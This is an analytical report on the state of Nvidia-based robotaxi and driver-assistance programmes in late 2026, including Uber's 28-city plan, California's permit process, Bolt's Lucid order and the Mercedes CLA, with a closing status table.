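As of December, the first launch date had not arrived, so the plan was not yet late. The plan appears to have been last restated publicly in Nvidia's September article. The March version called for cars running Nvidia's software in 28 cities. In September, Nvidia wrote that Uber was scaling up its Hyperion fleet to reach 28 cities, and listed 14 companies helping to bring Nvidia-powered robotaxis to Uber. Several of them, including Nuro, Wayve and Waabi, write their own driving software.

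This may just be loose wording. But if a car with Nuro's software on an Nvidia computer counts towards the 28 cities, Uber could reach its target without Alpamayo.

Uber's recent progress has come from other suppliers. On 2 December, Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reported that Uber customers there could now ride in fully driverless cars from Motional, which is mostly owned by Hyundai. A week earlier, Uber, Lucid and Nuro had begun fully driverless tests of Lucid's electric cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. Moon (2026), in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, describes these cars as almost ready for the public. They use Nuro's driving software and Nvidia's Thor computer, so they depend on Nvidia's hardware but not on Alpamayo.

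In August, Uber offered autonomous rides in seven cities and expected to reach as many as 15 by the end of the year, according to *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026). It also expected to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles over the coming years. Uber's partners include Waymo in Atlanta and Austin, Avride in Dallas, and Motional, according to Smart Cities Dive.

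Uber has alternatives even in the two cities where Nvidia's software is due to debut. In San Francisco, it plans to offer the Lucid cars from early 2027 and Rivian robotaxis from 2028. Rivian, an American carmaker, designs its own computer and software, and Fortune (2026) reports that Uber will invest up to $1.25 billion in it. Uber or its fleet partners expect to buy 10,000 Rivian robotaxis, with an option on 40,000 more. In Los Angeles, Uber plans to add robotaxis from Amazon's Zoox by mid-2027. S&P Global (2026) also reported a plan to introduce Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD there in 2026.

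If Nvidia's software is late, Uber loses one supplier among several. Nvidia has more to lose, because it wants to use this fleet to establish itself as a supplier of complete Level 4 software. It would also be entering a market in which Waymo is the early leader, according to Reuters' *Uber, Nvidia plan robotaxi rollout in 28 cities starting next year* (2026).

### What California requires

Two California state agencies, not the cities, license robotaxis in Los Angeles and San Francisco. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deploying the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission issues permits for carrying passengers, first in pilot rides that companies can't charge for, and then in a paid service. It also distinguishes between cars with and without a safety driver.

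To test an empty car, a company has to certify that the car is built for Level 4 or 5 and has already been tested in similar conditions. The company also needs a communication link between the car and a remote operator, and a plan for dealing with police and fire crews. For deployment, the department asks for a summary of test mileage and collisions, and each car needs a recorder that keeps the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash. The commission asks for a passenger safety plan for driverless rides.

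These rules do not set a crash rate that the cars must beat. They do not require a car to explain its decisions either, so Alpamayo's reasoning texts would help a company get a permit only if they helped engineers find and fix faults. The department can also restrict a service later, as it did in November when Waymo lost access to the state's freeways.

Nuro's progress gives an idea of how long this takes. It began testing the Lucid cars in the Bay Area with Uber in December 2025. On 8 May 2026, the commission allowed it to carry passengers in tests with a safety driver, and the driverless tests began on 24 November. Focal News' *Uber Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Bay Area* (2026) says the driverless tests are in four Silicon Valley cities, including Palo Alto and Sunnyvale, and that the public launch is planned for early 2027. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had earlier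 expected that launch in 2026.

Nuro took about five months to get from its first tests of this car to a passenger permit, and another six and a half to reach driverless tests. If Nvidia's fleet starts testing in January 2027 and moves at the same speed, it could open with operators in June, just within the announced window, and start driverless tests in December. Uber and Nvidia would then have about a year to get driverless cars running in 28 cities, even if "by 2028" means the end of that year.

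Nvidia might be quicker in California, where it got its first permit in 2016 to test with a safety driver. It can also prepare several cities at once. But other states and countries have their own rules, and some of the 28 cities would have to go through all three stages within months. The operator-led launches in California look achievable, but driverless service in 28 cities by 2028 looks very optimistic.

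### Bolt's 25,000 Lucid cars

Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing company, has made the clearest commitment to the Alpamayo Stack. In September 2026, it agreed with Lucid on at least 25,000 autonomous cars for Europe, to be built around Hyperion, but the deal did not settle who would supply the driving software. Bolt chose Nvidia on 21 October, according to *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026).

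The first cars will start driving in Madrid in 2027, if regulators approve. They will carry no riders and will collect driving data, which Bolt and Nvidia will use to adapt and validate the software for Europe. Germany and France are next. Bolt hasn't chosen a date for the first passengers or named the Lucid model that will go to Madrid. Lucid designed the September deal around its Midsize platform, whose first vehicle it has postponed to 2027.

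Bolt's planned fleet of 25,000 cars is more than five times the size of Waymo's, which had 4,488 at the time of its November recall. Waymo built its fleet over years of driverless service, while Bolt and Nvidia have not yet recorded a kilometre for this project. The planned fleet size is therefore better evidence of Bolt's ambitions than of the software's abilities.

Hyperion works with other driving software, so Bolt could in principle switch suppliers, but it would then have to repeat much of the testing. Lucid depends less on Nvidia's software, since its robotaxis for Uber use Nuro's and only those for Bolt use Nvidia's. For its own customers, Lucid plans to use Nvidia's full driving software and Hyperion in forthcoming models, according to Counterpoint Research.

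### Mercedes-Benz, JLR and the first production car

At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first passenger car with Alpamayo. The CLA isn't a robotaxi. Its most advanced driving function, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, can steer and brake through city traffic from one address to another, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. Mercedes developed the system with Nvidia and said in October that it expected German approval soon, 凤凰网 reported.

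It is unclear how much of Alpamayo is in the CLA. In August, seven months after Huang's presentation, Nvidia still expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models in late 2026 or early 2027. That is compatible with Huang's statement if such a model reaches the CLA through a later software update, but not if he meant cars that customers were already driving. The August fact sheet lists Mercedes among Nvidia's hardware partners and not among the organisations linked to Alpamayo, although Nvidia's September article connects the S-Class project with the open models.

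Mercedes and Nvidia extended their partnership on 16 October. In *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, Zurvas (2026) reports that they aim for "safe highly automated driving in the next decade", including Level 4 limousines. The agreement combines Alpamayo, Hyperion and Halos with MB.OS, Mercedes' own operating system for its cars. This timeline is much less urgent than the target of 28 cities by 2028.

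JLR, which makes Jaguars and Land Rovers, agreed in 2022 to build its new cars on Nvidia's in-car platform from 2025. Its link to Alpamayo is weaker. Nvidia named JLR, Lucid and Uber when it launched the open models in January, but its fact sheet describes such companies only as "showing interest", which it distinguishes from confirmed production use. JLR has also joined the group around Halos Safe, a framework that links simulations, road tests and fleet data so that regulators can trace safety evidence more easily. That could help JLR get a car approved with any driving software, not only Alpamayo.

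No carmaker appears to have confirmed a production vehicle with a distilled Alpamayo model by 5 December 2026, though Nvidia's target period had not yet ended. If such a vehicle appears by early 2027, it will probably use a network that Nvidia and the carmaker developed privately, because Alpamayo 2 Edge, the open model for cars, only came out in October. That leaves little time to adapt it, test it and get it approved.

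### Where each programme stands

Potter reported in October that no European project on Hyperion was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads. The table covers those projects, the American ones and Uber's main alternatives.

| Programme | What the companies announced | Nvidia's part | Human supervision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Nvidia | Robotaxis in 28 cities by 2028 | Hyperion, full driving software, open models | Operators at launch, none later | First launches due in the first half of 2027 |
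| Uber, Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia | Robotaxis based on the S-Class | Hyperion, full driving software, open models | None in the planned service | In development |
| Bolt and Lucid | At least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe | Hyperion, Alpamayo Stack | None in the planned service | Data collection due in Madrid in 2027, if approved |
| Mercedes-Benz CLA | Driver assistance in cities | Jointly developed driving software | Driver must watch the road | German approval expected soon, as of October |
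| Volvo Cars | Future cars for complex door-to-door routes | Hyperion, Alpamayo Stack | Unclear | In development |
| JLR | New cars on Nvidia's platform | In-car computers; interest in the open models | Unclear | No confirmed Alpamayo car |
| Volkswagen ID. Buzz AD | Autonomous van | Hyperion, with a choice of driving software | None in the planned service | On show in October |
| Einride | Self-driving trucks | Hyperion; open models for training and validation | None in the planned service | In development |
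| Uber and Autobrains | Robotaxis in Munich | Hyperion | None in the planned service | In development |
| Uber, Lucid and Nuro | Robotaxis in the Bay Area | Thor computer | None in the current tests | Public launch due in early 2027 |
| Uber and Motional | Robotaxis in Las Vegas | None in the driving software | None | Carrying passengers |

Motional's programme is the only one of these that gives the public driverless rides, and it uses Motional's own driving software. Download counts for the open models aren't evidence that robotaxis depend on Alpamayo, because they include students who run a single construction scene through it and carmakers' engineers who may only be using it to label recordings for a different network.
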